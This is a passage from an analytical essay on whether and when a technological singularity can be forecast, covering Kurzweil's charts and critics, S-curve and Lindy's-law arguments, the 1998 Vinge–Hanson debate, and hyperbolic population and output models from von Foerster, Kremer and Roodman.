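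This makes the chart worse for dating the singularity than Kelly supposed. Suppose the hyperbola ends in 2045 instead of 2005. An event 10,000 years before 2005 comes 10,040 years before the end instead of 10,000, a difference too small to see on the chart. An event 30 years before 2005 comes 70 years before the end instead of 30. Only events from the last few decades could distinguish the two dates, and Kurzweil's chart leaves them out.

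The choice of events is another weakness. The physicist Theodore Modis collected the data for a central chart in Kurzweil's book. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he admits that his sources included his own guesses and an assignment a biology professor had posted for a class. He also suggests that people remember more events from the recent past, which could make change seem to accelerate towards whatever date the list was made.

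### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied to Drum by email in 2005 and to Kelly in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006). He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a forecaster may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear, and even then must check that the technology will not reach a limit. He said he meant the chart to show only that change had accelerated in the past.

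He also denied ever having meant infinity. He compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but an outside observer has difficulty seeing in. He agreed with Kelly that the exponential is smooth and looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity is "not a discrete event".

Kurzweil's best argument is the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. It once grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and then 80,000, and only a few thousand scientists took any interest. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. Both rises are three doublings and look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second changed the way much of the world lived and worked.

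Kelly is right that neither the steepness of the curve nor the logarithmic chart can date a singularity, and Kurzweil concedes most of this in his reply. But only a relative horizon, set as a multiple of the current level, is always near, because on an exponential it stays the same number of years ahead. Kurzweil's billionfold level is an absolute horizon, a fixed level that gets a year closer every year while the trend holds. A chart drawn in the year 3006 may still show a singularity approaching, as Kelly predicts, but on an unbroken exponential, technology would have passed Kurzweil's level centuries earlier.

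Kurzweil needs a reason, independent of the curve, why his level is special. In the Arpanet example, the number of people in the world provides one, because a network reaches a noticeable share of them with tens of millions of nodes but not with tens of thousands. No comparable fact makes a billion times all human intelligence a special level. The point at which machines can take over their own design would be a better candidate, since it would change how progress happens, but Kurzweil does not derive 2045 from it.

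### Must fast growth feel like an explosion?

Ed Felten, who like Kurzweil expects no literal singularity, asks in a second post for Princeton CITP whether exponential growth could still amount to an explosion. A savings account that pays 1 per cent a year grows exponentially, doubling in about 70 years, but never makes its owner suddenly rich. Even a short doubling time is not enough for an explosion. Computing power has doubled roughly every 18 months for about fifty years, a ten-billion-fold gain, yet in Felten's view this has changed life gradually and left human existence fundamentally the same. He attributes this to diminishing returns, with each doubling of computing power bringing only a modest improvement in the things people care about, such as health.

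Felten suspects that designing machines has diminishing returns too. If machine intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, then over time T it grows roughly as T·log T, only slightly faster than linearly. He compares this to chess, where exponential gains in hardware and algorithms brought only a linear rise in Elo ratings.

Felten's argument weakens the link between computing power and its effects, on which Kurzweil's date depends. It doesn't rule out an absolute horizon, because slow growth also reaches fixed levels. Chess programs, for example, beat the world champion after decades of steady improvement. The comparison also depends on the choice of scale, since Elo is logarithmic. Felten presents his claim about machine design as plausible rather than demonstrated.

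In his first post, he claims more broadly that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In a comment on that post at CITP, Paul Christiano replied that the growth rate of the human population rose from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and eventually 1 per cent.

### When will the curve bend?

Modis believes that there are no lasting exponentials in nature, only S-curves in their early stages. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, whose growth is proportional both to the level already reached and to the room left below a ceiling M:

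X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))

Here α is the initial growth rate and t0 is the date at which X reaches half its ceiling. When X has reached a fraction x of its ceiling, the exponential it first resembled exceeds it by a fraction x/(1 − x) of X. At 13 per cent of the ceiling, the difference is 15 per cent, and Modis considers this the point at which people can tell the two curves apart.

He then argues that a growth process cannot seriously affect society until it has reached about a tenth of its ceiling. In his three examples, American oil production, Moore's law and world population, he places the "knee" between 7 and 13 per cent of the ceiling. A trend that has begun to transform society could therefore grow at most 14-fold from that point, which is fewer than four doublings, while Kurzweil's date for the singularity would require dozens.

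This second step is weak. Modis supports it by analogy with tree seedlings. Rabbits may eat a seedling, or larger animals may trample it, until it reaches about a tenth of its full height. He placed each knee by judgement, and before fitting the Moore's law curve to the data, he made it level off by the late 2020s.

Kurzweil responds to the S-curve objection by arguing that new methods replace exhausted ones. Modis replies that a series of S-curves is part of a larger S-curve, which levels off in turn. Kurzweil does not dispute that growth must end some day, but he expects the limits of matter and energy to constrain it only after this century. They disagree about how high the ceiling is, and early data provide little evidence about that. At 1 per cent of its ceiling, an S-curve lies only 1 per cent below the exponential it initially follows, a gap smaller than the scatter in most measurements.

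Modis's own forecasts show that curve-fitting can predict well but can also fail. From data up to 1988, he predicted that AIDS would level off at about 2.3 per cent of all deaths in the United States, and the figures for the next ten years matched his forecast. But when he fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in the year 2700, with an uncertainty of 75 per cent either way. Population growth had already slowed visibly during the twentieth century.

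In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post about S-curves, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential bends but argues that forecasters tend to announce the bend too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and official forecasts repeatedly predicted the same for the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data on AI task horizons and predicted a slowdown, but the next AI model released did not follow their curve.

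Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they do not show how often such forecasts fail. He also gives an example that favours Modis. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

Alexander advises studying the process behind a trend. Where nobody understands that process, he falls back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In his version, a trend that is A years old has a chance of A/(A + s) of surviving another s years. If the present AI trend began in 2019, it has an even chance of lasting seven more years from 2026 and a 22 per cent chance of ending within two. Under this rule, the median end date moves two years later for every year that the trend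 survives. In 2026 it is 2033, and if the trend is still intact in 2030, it will be 2041.

How much a bend would delay an absolute horizon depends on where the ceiling is. In the earlier example, an exponential reaches a level 1,024 times today's in 20 years. If growth instead follows a logistic curve with a ceiling at twice that level, it takes 22 years. With a ceiling 10 per cent above the level it takes 27 years, and with a ceiling below the level technology never reaches it. If Modis is right that at most 14-fold growth remains, technology will never change by a factor of 1,024, so a forecaster with that foresight factor has no predictive horizon.

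## Does foresight grow with the forecaster?

The calculations so far kept the foresight factor K constant. If better technology also improves people's foresight, the horizon may recede faster than those formulas imply. Members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to transform human life through technology, argued about this in September 1998, during the two weeks of open discussion that followed the written comments Hanson had collected on Vinge's idea.

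### The argument for a horizon nobody reaches

Lorrey argued that technology amplifies people's intelligence, so they can imagine more of the future than before. In his view, this offsets the effect that anyone extrapolating Moore's law expects, which is that technology brings the incomprehensible part of the future ever closer. He sketched a curve of advancement over time, with the observer always at the centre and always calling themselves human. As observers climb, the curve ahead steepens, but their ability to see up it grows enough to compensate. "Superhuman" therefore only ever refers to the next stretch of the curve. Lorrey was sure that some people alive in 1998 already found the society of the internet superhumanly incomprehensible.

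Emmanuel Charpentier agreed the next day. He thought there might be a series of horizons, in every field of knowledge and ability, and that people were always walking towards them. Predictions of a single change that would end history reminded him of Karl Marx. But he admitted that the change might look like doom to him too if it came very quickly, or if he and his descendants had no part in it.

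Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen commentators, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon implies an observer. Different people meet it at different points, and it moves as they do. He also doubted that anyone at the time had a good model of modern civilisation. He wrote that if a singularity is the point at which people can no longer predict the system they live in, most people had already passed it.

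### When K grows with technology

Lorrey gave no equation, but a simple one captures his idea. Let foresight grow as a power of technology, K = X^b, where b is a positive number. The condition for the horizon, X(t + h) = K · X(t), then becomes

X(t + h) = X(t)^(1+b)

On an exponential, X = e^(rt), this gives

h = bt

Here t is the number of years since X was 1, when K was also 1 and the forecaster could see nothing ahead. Suppose that technology doubles every two years and b is 1/2. In year 40, after twenty doublings, K is 1,024 and the forecaster sees the usual 20 years ahead. In year 50 the forecaster sees 25 years ahead. The horizon recedes by 18 months every year, which is more than fast enough to support Lorrey's conclusion that it never arrives. The conclusion doesn't depend on his argument, because a constant K also keeps the horizon from arriving on an exponential.

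Lorrey, however, described a curve that steepens while foresight just keeps pace, which fits a double exponential better. If X = exp(e^(at)), the condition gives

h = ln(1 + b) / a

and the distance is constant. When the growth rate doubles every ten years and b is 1, the forecaster always sees ten years ahead. With a constant K, the view on such a curve shrinks towards zero.

On a hyperbola, growing foresight does not rescue the forecaster. In its simplest form, X = 1/(T − t), the condition becomes

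T − (t + h) = (T − t)^(1+b)

The left side is the gap between the horizon and T, which is positive at every date before T, however large b is. Take the curve from the first section, which equals 1 eighty years before T, and let b be 1. With 40 years left, the forecaster can see 20 years ahead. With 20 left, the forecaster can see 15 years ahead, and with five left, all but the last 16 weeks. The visible share of the remaining time keeps rising, but the view shortens because so little time remains. Any finite K leaves the horizon short of T, whatever rule sets it.

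Nobody has measured b, and it could be zero or negative. Better instruments and faster computers raise K, but the world that forecasters study also comes to contain cleverer people and machines, whose behaviour may be harder to predict. The value of b probably also differs from one question to another.

### A mind whose clock speeds up

Although growing foresight cannot carry a forecaster's view past T, a mind that runs ever faster might never experience T at all. Suppose that a mind runs on the technology that X measures, and lives through X years of its own in each calendar year. On the hyperbola X = 1/(T − t), adding up its own time s gives

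s = −ln(T − t)

Therefore T − t = e^(−s), and

X = e^s

By its own clock, this mind experiences ordinary exponential growth. As calendar time approaches T, s increases without limit. On the eighty-year curve, successive doublings take 40, 20, 10 and 5 calendar years, but the mind experiences each as about 55 years. If its foresight factor stays at 1,024, its horizon is always about 555 of its own years away. The mind never reaches T by its own clock, although people with ordinary clocks reach it after 80 years.

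In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined such a life for a society of software minds in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing unless they can look outside, in which case they see the universe outside slow down and finally stop. If the speed-up is hyperbolic, their infinite future fits into a finite amount of outside time.

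Hutter pointed out that the reverse happens at a black hole. An astronaut who falls in reaches the centre after a finite time on their own watch, while a distant observer never sees them cross the horizon. The blog post *The event horizon is near* uses black holes to support something like Lorrey's view, since an event horizon always looks further down to an observer falling towards it. But the comparison fails for time, because the falling observer crosses the horizon after a finite wait.

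A closer parallel is the physicist Frank Tipler's proposal that a collapsing universe could reach a state of infinite information at its final singularity. Sandberg notes that the universe's inhabitants would reach that point in finite proper time, the time an ideal clock would show, but not in finite subjective time, so they would never experience an "after". Likewise, the fast mind never experiences a world beyond T, so it loses nothing by being unable to see past T.

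All this depends on how much of the growth in technology goes into speed. Let the mind's clock run at X^p times the normal rate, and let technology follow the general equation dX/dt = gX^φ. By the mind's own time,

dX/ds = gX^(φ−p)

and the mind never meets an infinity as long as φ − p is at most 1. On the eighty-year curve, where φ is 2, the clock must speed up at least in proportion to X. If it speeds up only as the square root of X, the mind lives through 160 years of its own and then arrives at T. At the exponent of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues derived for fully automated AI research, a clock that speeds up as X^0.39 would be enough. Hutter also considered a society that uses its extra computing power to add more minds instead of faster ones. Its members would reach T on the same date as everyone else, and after the same number of years.

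Thinking faster does not by itself make a forecaster wiser, and the physical world does not speed up to match. If a new generation of chips takes three months to manufacture, a mind running a thousand times faster than a human waits 250 subjective years for the chips. Hutter observed that if a mind speeds up and its environment does not, the mind has more time to think but receives less information per thought, so its decisions are better reasoned but less informed.

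Such delays would also keep the growth finite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the time for one round of improvement is very unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero, as a true singularity would require. The hyperbola would then stop describing technology some time before T. The fast mind would experience a very long but finite time before T, which would be an ordinary date for that mind and for everyone else.

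### Whose horizon is it?

In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 19 September, Vinge (1998) accepted part of Lorrey's argument. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly see a horizon, and he saw an advantage in the word "horizon" because it implies that change goes on. But he kept "singularity" for two reasons.

People could adapt to earlier technological horizons because human minds are flexible, but Vinge expected the coming change to be about as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. He acknowledged that "augmented participants might take it in stride".

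Lorrey assumed that the people who approach the singularity grow along with it. If machines improve and unaided people do not, the two groups have different horizons. Suppose that an unaided person can follow technology only up to a fixed level L. That person's foresight factor is K = L/X, which falls as technology rises. L is then an absolute horizon, which on an exponential curve gets a year closer every year. On the same curve, a machine whose K stays constant has a horizon that stays the same distance away.

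Lorrey partly acknowledged this. He expected anyone too many software generations behind to become obsolete in their career and culture, and told them not to feel bad, since there would always be niches and reservations for them. That offers little reassurance to someone who wants to know whether the future will become unpredictable for ordinary people.

The forecaster may also be an organisation. Damien Sullivan, another participant, had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747, and concluded that companies were already a kind of superhuman intelligence. Chislenko likewise thought that research organisations might build increasingly accurate models of society, even as change became too fast for unaided individuals to analyse. A person who cannot forecast can therefore consult an organisation or a machine that can, but is still limited by how much of the answer they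 can follow and whether they have good reason to trust it.

Hutter expected even this help to end. For a while, the fast minds could pass information to people as quickly as people could absorb it. People could also record what the machines did and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Eventually they could measure only coarse statistical properties. A society that stored its information as compactly as possible would look like random noise from outside, because perfect compression removes every recognisable pattern. Hutter called these scenarios caricatures, and a real society of machines might have reasons to remain understandable to people.

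Vinge's other reason for keeping the term "singularity" concerned personal identity. A traveller who walks towards a horizon is still the same person on arrival, but Vinge doubted that someone who became greater than human would be. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child, and thought it too large for the image of a horizon, even if the child could be called an enhanced embryo. He also had in mind distributed computer systems whose component processes might one day be as capable as people, which would strain the idea of a lasting self.

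If nobody remains the same person through the change, no one's foresight has grown, because a better forecaster has replaced the old one. Chislenko had noticed the same problem, and called improvement beyond recognition "death forward". He proposed giving up the idea of a fixed identity and thinking of oneself as a process. He and Vinge disagreed less about what might happen than about whether people should regard the result as themselves. That question matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to welcome the change, but either way, a person living today cannot use a successor's foresight.

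### A wall or a fog?

Hanson thought that the future fades into a fog of possibilities, as it always has, rather than disappearing at a sharp horizon. Vinge's goldfish comparison implies that no mind can understand a much more intelligent one, but Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly about anything. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of ideas, and restricted ones. Humans are general in this sense, so Hanson expected them to be able to grasp the general nature of much more capable minds.

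This is a good argument against complete incomprehensibility, but understanding how something works is not the same as predicting it. You can understand a lottery machine without knowing the winning numbers. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist who, like Hanson, doubted that the future is unknowable, made the same distinction.

Nielsen argued that forecasters need very little to make a prediction, because a future is completely unpredictable only if they must give every possibility the same probability. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Even where forecasters cannot tell what a superhuman AI will do, they can rule some things out. Relativity gives strong grounds for believing that no machine will send signals faster than light. There are also problems that no conventional computer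 can solve efficiently, however clever its programmer, such as working out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it.

People can also discover such limits long before the technology they constrain exists. In 1982, physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. A limit of this kind holds before and after a jump, and still holds once technology has grown K-fold. It rules out some possibilities, but we can't use it to predict which of the others will occur, and Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about the social and political institutions of such a future.

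Bostrom argued that a forecaster who knew a superintelligence's values could predict the outcome it would bring about, without knowing how it would do so. People will build the first superintelligence, he reasoned, so its values will probably be among those that influential people hold at the time. Each set of values has some state of the world that satisfies it best, and a superintelligence would steer towards that state. Bostrom made this conditional on the builders avoiding any serious mistake, so the forecast depends on their competence as well as their intentions. He also conceded that it might be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter would, for example, contain the most pleasure, or to imagine living in such a world.

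Hal Finney, a regular on the list, took up the popular comparison of people with insects. Insects may understand nothing, but their instincts contain a working model of their surroundings. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans. Its model is correct on this one point, since some humans do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without understanding human society. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict the aspects of superhuman behaviour that affect them most directly.

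The example is less reassuring than Finney made it sound. Insects evolved their instincts over many generations as individuals with worse instincts died. People who meet the first superhuman minds will not have gone through such selection. A butterfly's model also omits insecticides and ploughs, which can affect the butterfly far more than a child with a net.

Dan Clemmensen, one of Vinge's supporters, had argued on the same list in July 1998 that no one could assign a probability to any physically possible action of a superintelligence. Hanson replied that Clemmensen probably could not calculate the temperature of a black hole either, though other people could. Clemmensen answered that he could look that up or ask an expert. Nobody can do the same for minds that do not yet exist. Eugene Leitl, another supporter, called it dangerous to believe in useful forecasts across decades of dramatic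 growth, because they create an illusion of sensible planning. His warning applies to Bostrom's forecast in particular, since someone who wrongly believes they know the outcome may plan worse than someone who admits ignorance.

In his replies to the commentators, Vinge defended a weaker claim than the one they had attacked. He said that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found it more and more plausible that, much as Hanson argued, a superhuman mind might have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, supported by extraordinarily good intuition. He also accepted Nielsen's examples of clear goals that would remain out of reach, although he had once suggested that any measurable goal a human could state might become attainable. He still asserted that progress would become "qualitatively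 less understandable" than in the past, and he thought that if the transition was slow, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death.

Hanson had few objections to that milder wording and said that the central issue was now timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that a billion years of further progress could produce a world we find very hard to envision. Vinge expected superhuman AI within a few decades and a change of that size within a few years after that. They no longer disagreed much about K, the amount of change in the K-fold model that makes forecasting fail, but they still disagreed about how soon that change would come.

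Vinge based his case for speed on an analogy with evolution. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, he wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such simulations even faster to bring a comparable change. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors that drive it, and objected that the historical record did not fit. Growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. Over the last century, computers had become vastly faster without much increase in the economy's growth rate.

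## Hyperbolic growth in population and economic output

Human brains may have worked at the same speed throughout Hanson's hundred thousand years, but their number rose from a few million to several billion. If every extra person adds to a stock of ideas that everyone can use, population growth speeds itself up, and in the simplest equation for this process the population becomes infinite on a definite date. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois produced a population curve that put that date at 13 November 2026. When that day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

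### The doomsday equation

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) contrasted people with other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for a fixed supply of food, so their population growth slows as they multiply. People, however, can communicate and form coalitions. The three researchers supposed that a well-connected population acts almost like a single player in a game against nature, and that a larger coalition plays better. If so, the growth rate should rise with the number of people.

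To test this they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted the formula

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99

Here N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87. The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7 per cent, and the date had a margin of error of ±5.5 years. The fraction 0.87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, Gibbs (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke.

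Because the exponent 0.99 is so close to 1, N is nearly a constant divided by τ, and each doubling takes half the time that remains, as on the hyperbola in the first section. A doubling should have taken about a thousand years at the time of Christ and 33 years in 1960. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, uses the formula to get a doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

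Von Foerster and colleagues also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives a plausible population of about 200,000 a million years ago, but a population of one, "Adam", 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They expected the formula to fail in the remote past, when its assumption that everyone could communicate did not hold.

### Why more people meant faster growth

The 1960 paper was not based on an economic model. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), deriving the same kind of curve from two assumptions.

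The first is about ideas. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, and each person is assumed to have the same chance of inventing something whatever the size of the population. If P is population, A is the level of technology and c is the research productivity of one person, technology grows at the rate

(dA/dt) / A = cP

The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less than the one before. Kremer writes output as A·P^α, with α below 1, which makes income per person A·P^(α−1). Population rises when income is above some level ȳ and falls when it is below, so it settles where income equals ȳ:

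P = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 2/3, a doubling of technology allows eight times as many people to live at the same income. Population then grows three times as fast as technology, or in general 1/(1−α) times as fast. Putting in the growth rate of technology from the first assumption gives

dP/dt = (c/(1−α)) · P²

This is the growth equation from the first section with φ = 2. The equation for any population that grows at a constant percentage rate has one factor of P on the right-hand side. The second factor comes from ideas, because a larger population produces more of them.

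Contact between people affects hyperbolic growth but not exponential growth. If two separate groups each grow by 1 per cent a year, so does their total, whether or not they meet. But if a hyperbolically growing population splits into equal halves that share no ideas, each half at first grows at half the former percentage rate and takes twice as long to reach its doomsday.

Kremer answers the objection that populous countries have often been poor and uninventive by arguing that the relevant population is everyone whose inventions a country can use. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was far richer, because it had the skills and institutions to apply technology from the rest of the world. The result also doesn't depend on ideas staying equally easy to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, the growth rate of population is proportional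 to P^(2/3) instead of P. φ is then about 1.67, and population still reaches infinity in finite time.

Feedback between population and technology can produce either a singularity at a fixed date or growth that keeps accelerating without one, depending on the exact form of the equations. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) describes a model that Ronald Lee published in 1988, in which population and technology also speed each other up. Lee related their growth rates to the logarithms of their levels, and his solutions are double exponentials, which never reach infinity.

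### Kremer's test

Kremer took population estimates from one million BC to 1990 and compared the growth rate in each of 37 intervals with the population at its start. Annual growth was 0.524 percentage points higher for each additional billion people (standard error 0.026). If technology had advanced independently of population, the two would have been unrelated. The fitted line ran almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and accounted for 92 per cent of the variation. Leaving out everything before 200 BC barely changed the result. The constants in von Foerster's 1960 equation imply nearly the same figure, about 0.55 points per billion.

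The coefficient is less certain than that agreement suggests. It doubled to 1.11 when Kremer used only eleven evenly spaced observations, probably in part because average growth over a long period of acceleration is higher than growth at the start of it.

On a hyperbola with φ = 2, the time left is one divided by the current growth rate, so the coefficient can be used to convert any population figure into a doomsday date. Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Kremer's population figures for 800, 1600 and 1800 give doomsday dates of 1667, 1950 and 2012. The errors are about as large as von Foerster and colleagues claimed, but all three dates are earlier than the 1960 paper's doomsday. Kremer's figure for AD 1 gives a date in the 1120s, and his figure for 1990 gives the end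 of 2025. The predicted date moved later for most of history because population grew more slowly than the coefficient implies, and it stabilized only in the last two or three centuries. Charlemagne also could not have known the coefficient, which depends heavily on growth since 1700.

A correlation over time also cannot show that population caused technology to accelerate, since technology might have accelerated on its own. Kremer argues that if population had no effect, φ would have to be about four to match the record. The doubling of technology after the Second World War would then have raised its growth rate eightfold, but no such increase occurred. He also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with more land, and therefore more people to begin with, had faster technological change. This comparison is better evidence than the correlation over time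 because all the societies had the same amount of time to develop.

### When population left the curve

The table compares the 1960 formula with later estimates. The estimates up to 1990 are from Kremer, the one for 2000 is from DeLong (1998), and the last is from DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate (billions) |
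|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6 |
| October 2026 | about 2,000 | 8.3 |

For three decades after publication, the population exceeded the formula's predictions, by 13 per cent in 1970. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates the formula's failure to around 1993, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The formula predicted today's population for 2004.

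Bradshaw (2026) finds that the link between more people and faster growth broke down in the 1950s, and that from 1962 the growth rate fell consistently as population rose. In Kremer's figures, growth peaked at 2.0 per cent a year in the 1960s and dropped to 1.8 per cent in the 1980s, when the formula predicted 2.4. Growth was already slightly below the predicted rate in the 1970s, but population had started that decade well above the formula's curve, which took some twenty years to catch up. The forecast therefore still looked successful through the 1980s to anyone who checked only the number of people, even though the growth rate showed that the law behind it no longer held.

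Kremer's fuller model explains the break from hyperbolic growth without famine or overcrowding. In the simple version, population adjusts at once to any improvement in technology, so income never rises. Real populations take time to grow, so they fall behind as technology speeds up, and income per person starts to climb. Higher income at first means more surviving children, but at high incomes parents' time is worth more, children stay longer in education, and families get smaller. Once technology advances faster than population can grow at any income, people keep getting richer and population growth declines, which undermines the acceleration that caused it. Kremer worked this out three decades after growth had peaked, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

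Income is also only part of the explanation. De Silva and Tenreyro note that the typical woman today has two fewer children than the typical woman in a country at a similar level of development had in 1960. They argue that social and economic factors are far from enough to explain how quickly fertility fell, and point to the programmes that many governments ran to slow population growth by promoting information about contraception and making it easier to get.

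The doomsday date depended on a feedback loop in which more people produced more ideas, more ideas produced more output, and more output supported more people. While the loop held, the date stayed near 2026 despite two centuries of wars and new technologies. Once more output stopped leading to more people, the growth rate fell as population rose. This means that φ is below 1, and the equation then has no date at which population becomes infinite.

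The predictive horizon changed in the same way. According to the formula, a forecaster in 1960 who could see ahead until population doubled (K = 2) had a horizon in 1993 or 1994. In 1990, the horizon would have been 2008, only 18 years away. Today population may never double again, in which case such a forecaster has no horizon.

### The date passes

In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues wrote that society needed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds temperature. This would require cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or a little over two children per family. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult, and mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on larger families.

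The world has since reached their target without such central control. According to Mapping Ignorance, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis that finds humanity is probably below replacement fertility, the number of children per woman that keeps a population constant in the long run. The population is still growing for now because the many people born in earlier decades are having children and living longer.

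In October 2026 *Science*, which had published the original paper, marked the approaching date with a retrospective by Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) says that Birchenall credits the paper for its innovative model and early success and also describes its ultimate failure. Rocha objects that this treats the paper as a sincere forecast. Von Foerster had told him it was a tongue-in-cheek way to show that a stationary model was hopeless and that people should act before the planet's limits did it for them. On Rocha's reading, von Foerster and his co-authors expected a regulating feedback to appear, and their larger point was that past data cannot be used to predict a system that adapts.

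The paper supports only part of this. It argues that people can and should control their numbers, but doesn't predict that they will. It also extrapolates about food, concluding "with considerable confidence" that technology would feed everyone for at least three more generations. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's archive and could not determine what he had intended. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the article seriously in the letters pages of *Science*, and never wrote about human population again. The drafts show that he and his co-authors changed the fate of humanity from "choke" to "be squeezed", which is some evidence that they chose their wording for effect.

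In Gibbs's article, Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation, in which the growth rate can only rise, but unfair to the paper, which ends with a call for people to make that choice. The equation also fails within its margin of error. If doomsday were at the late end of the range, in the spring of 2032, the same constants would require about 33 billion people today.

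### From population to output

Economic growth can keep accelerating even if population growth slows. A richer world can pay for more researchers, better education and more equipment even without more people. In *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Straus), the economist Andrew Scott presents new research finding that lower birth rates have not reduced GDP. This is reassuring for a country with few births, because it can still use ideas from other countries, but the world as a whole has no outside source of ideas.

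Kremer's paper makes a gloomier calculation for the world, using a research equation from the economist Charles Jones in which technology grows steadily only as long as population does. Fitted to both modern growth and the older population record, the equation gives 2 per cent technological growth for every 1 per cent of population growth. If population stopped growing, technological growth would then fade towards zero, and a forecaster who can foresee technology up to a fixed multiple of today's level would see further and further ahead in time.

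Roodman's paper points the other way. He models gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. If y is output, its growth rate in his model is roughly

s · y^B + δ + random shocks

where s and δ are constants and B measures how strongly the size of the economy speeds up its growth. B corresponds to φ − 1. The random shocks let him treat history as one of many possible paths. An epidemic might have delayed the wheel by a thousand years, for example, and everything after it would have come later. A model of this kind gives a probability distribution for output at each date, where von Foerster's gave a single curve, and it allows for the possibility that growth never explodes at all.

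Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by 46 per cent, and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. Starting from output in 2019, the model reaches infinity at a median date of 2047. Its randomness makes the date uncertain, but the probability that output never reaches infinity is only about 10^−69. Because infinite output would break the laws of physics, Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources.

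The predicted date of infinite output depends heavily on the starting growth rate. Without shocks and with δ at zero, the time left is 1/(B × the current growth rate). For output to become infinite 28 years after 2019, it would already have to be growing by about 6.5 per cent a year. The model predicts growth that fast because the economy is large, but output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.6 per cent a year. Starting from that rate, the same B gives a date around 2069, and moving B up or down by one standard error shifts it by only four or five years. If growth stayed at 3.6 per cent, repeating the calculation each year would always give a date fifty years away.

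Roodman acknowledges that recent history is in tension with hyperbolic growth, since output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820 with no sustained acceleration. He answers that economists have no good theory of why growth should be so steady. The standard models produce a constant rate only if the modeller assumes that technology or population independently grows at a fixed rate. Population is the most natural candidate, but its growth in the United States fell to a quarter of its earlier rate over those two centuries while income per person kept rising at much the same pace. This is a fair objection to treating 2 per cent growth as a law of nature, but it does not show that the hyperbolic model is right, because growth has been steady even if nobody can explain why.

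### How much weight can the early data bear?

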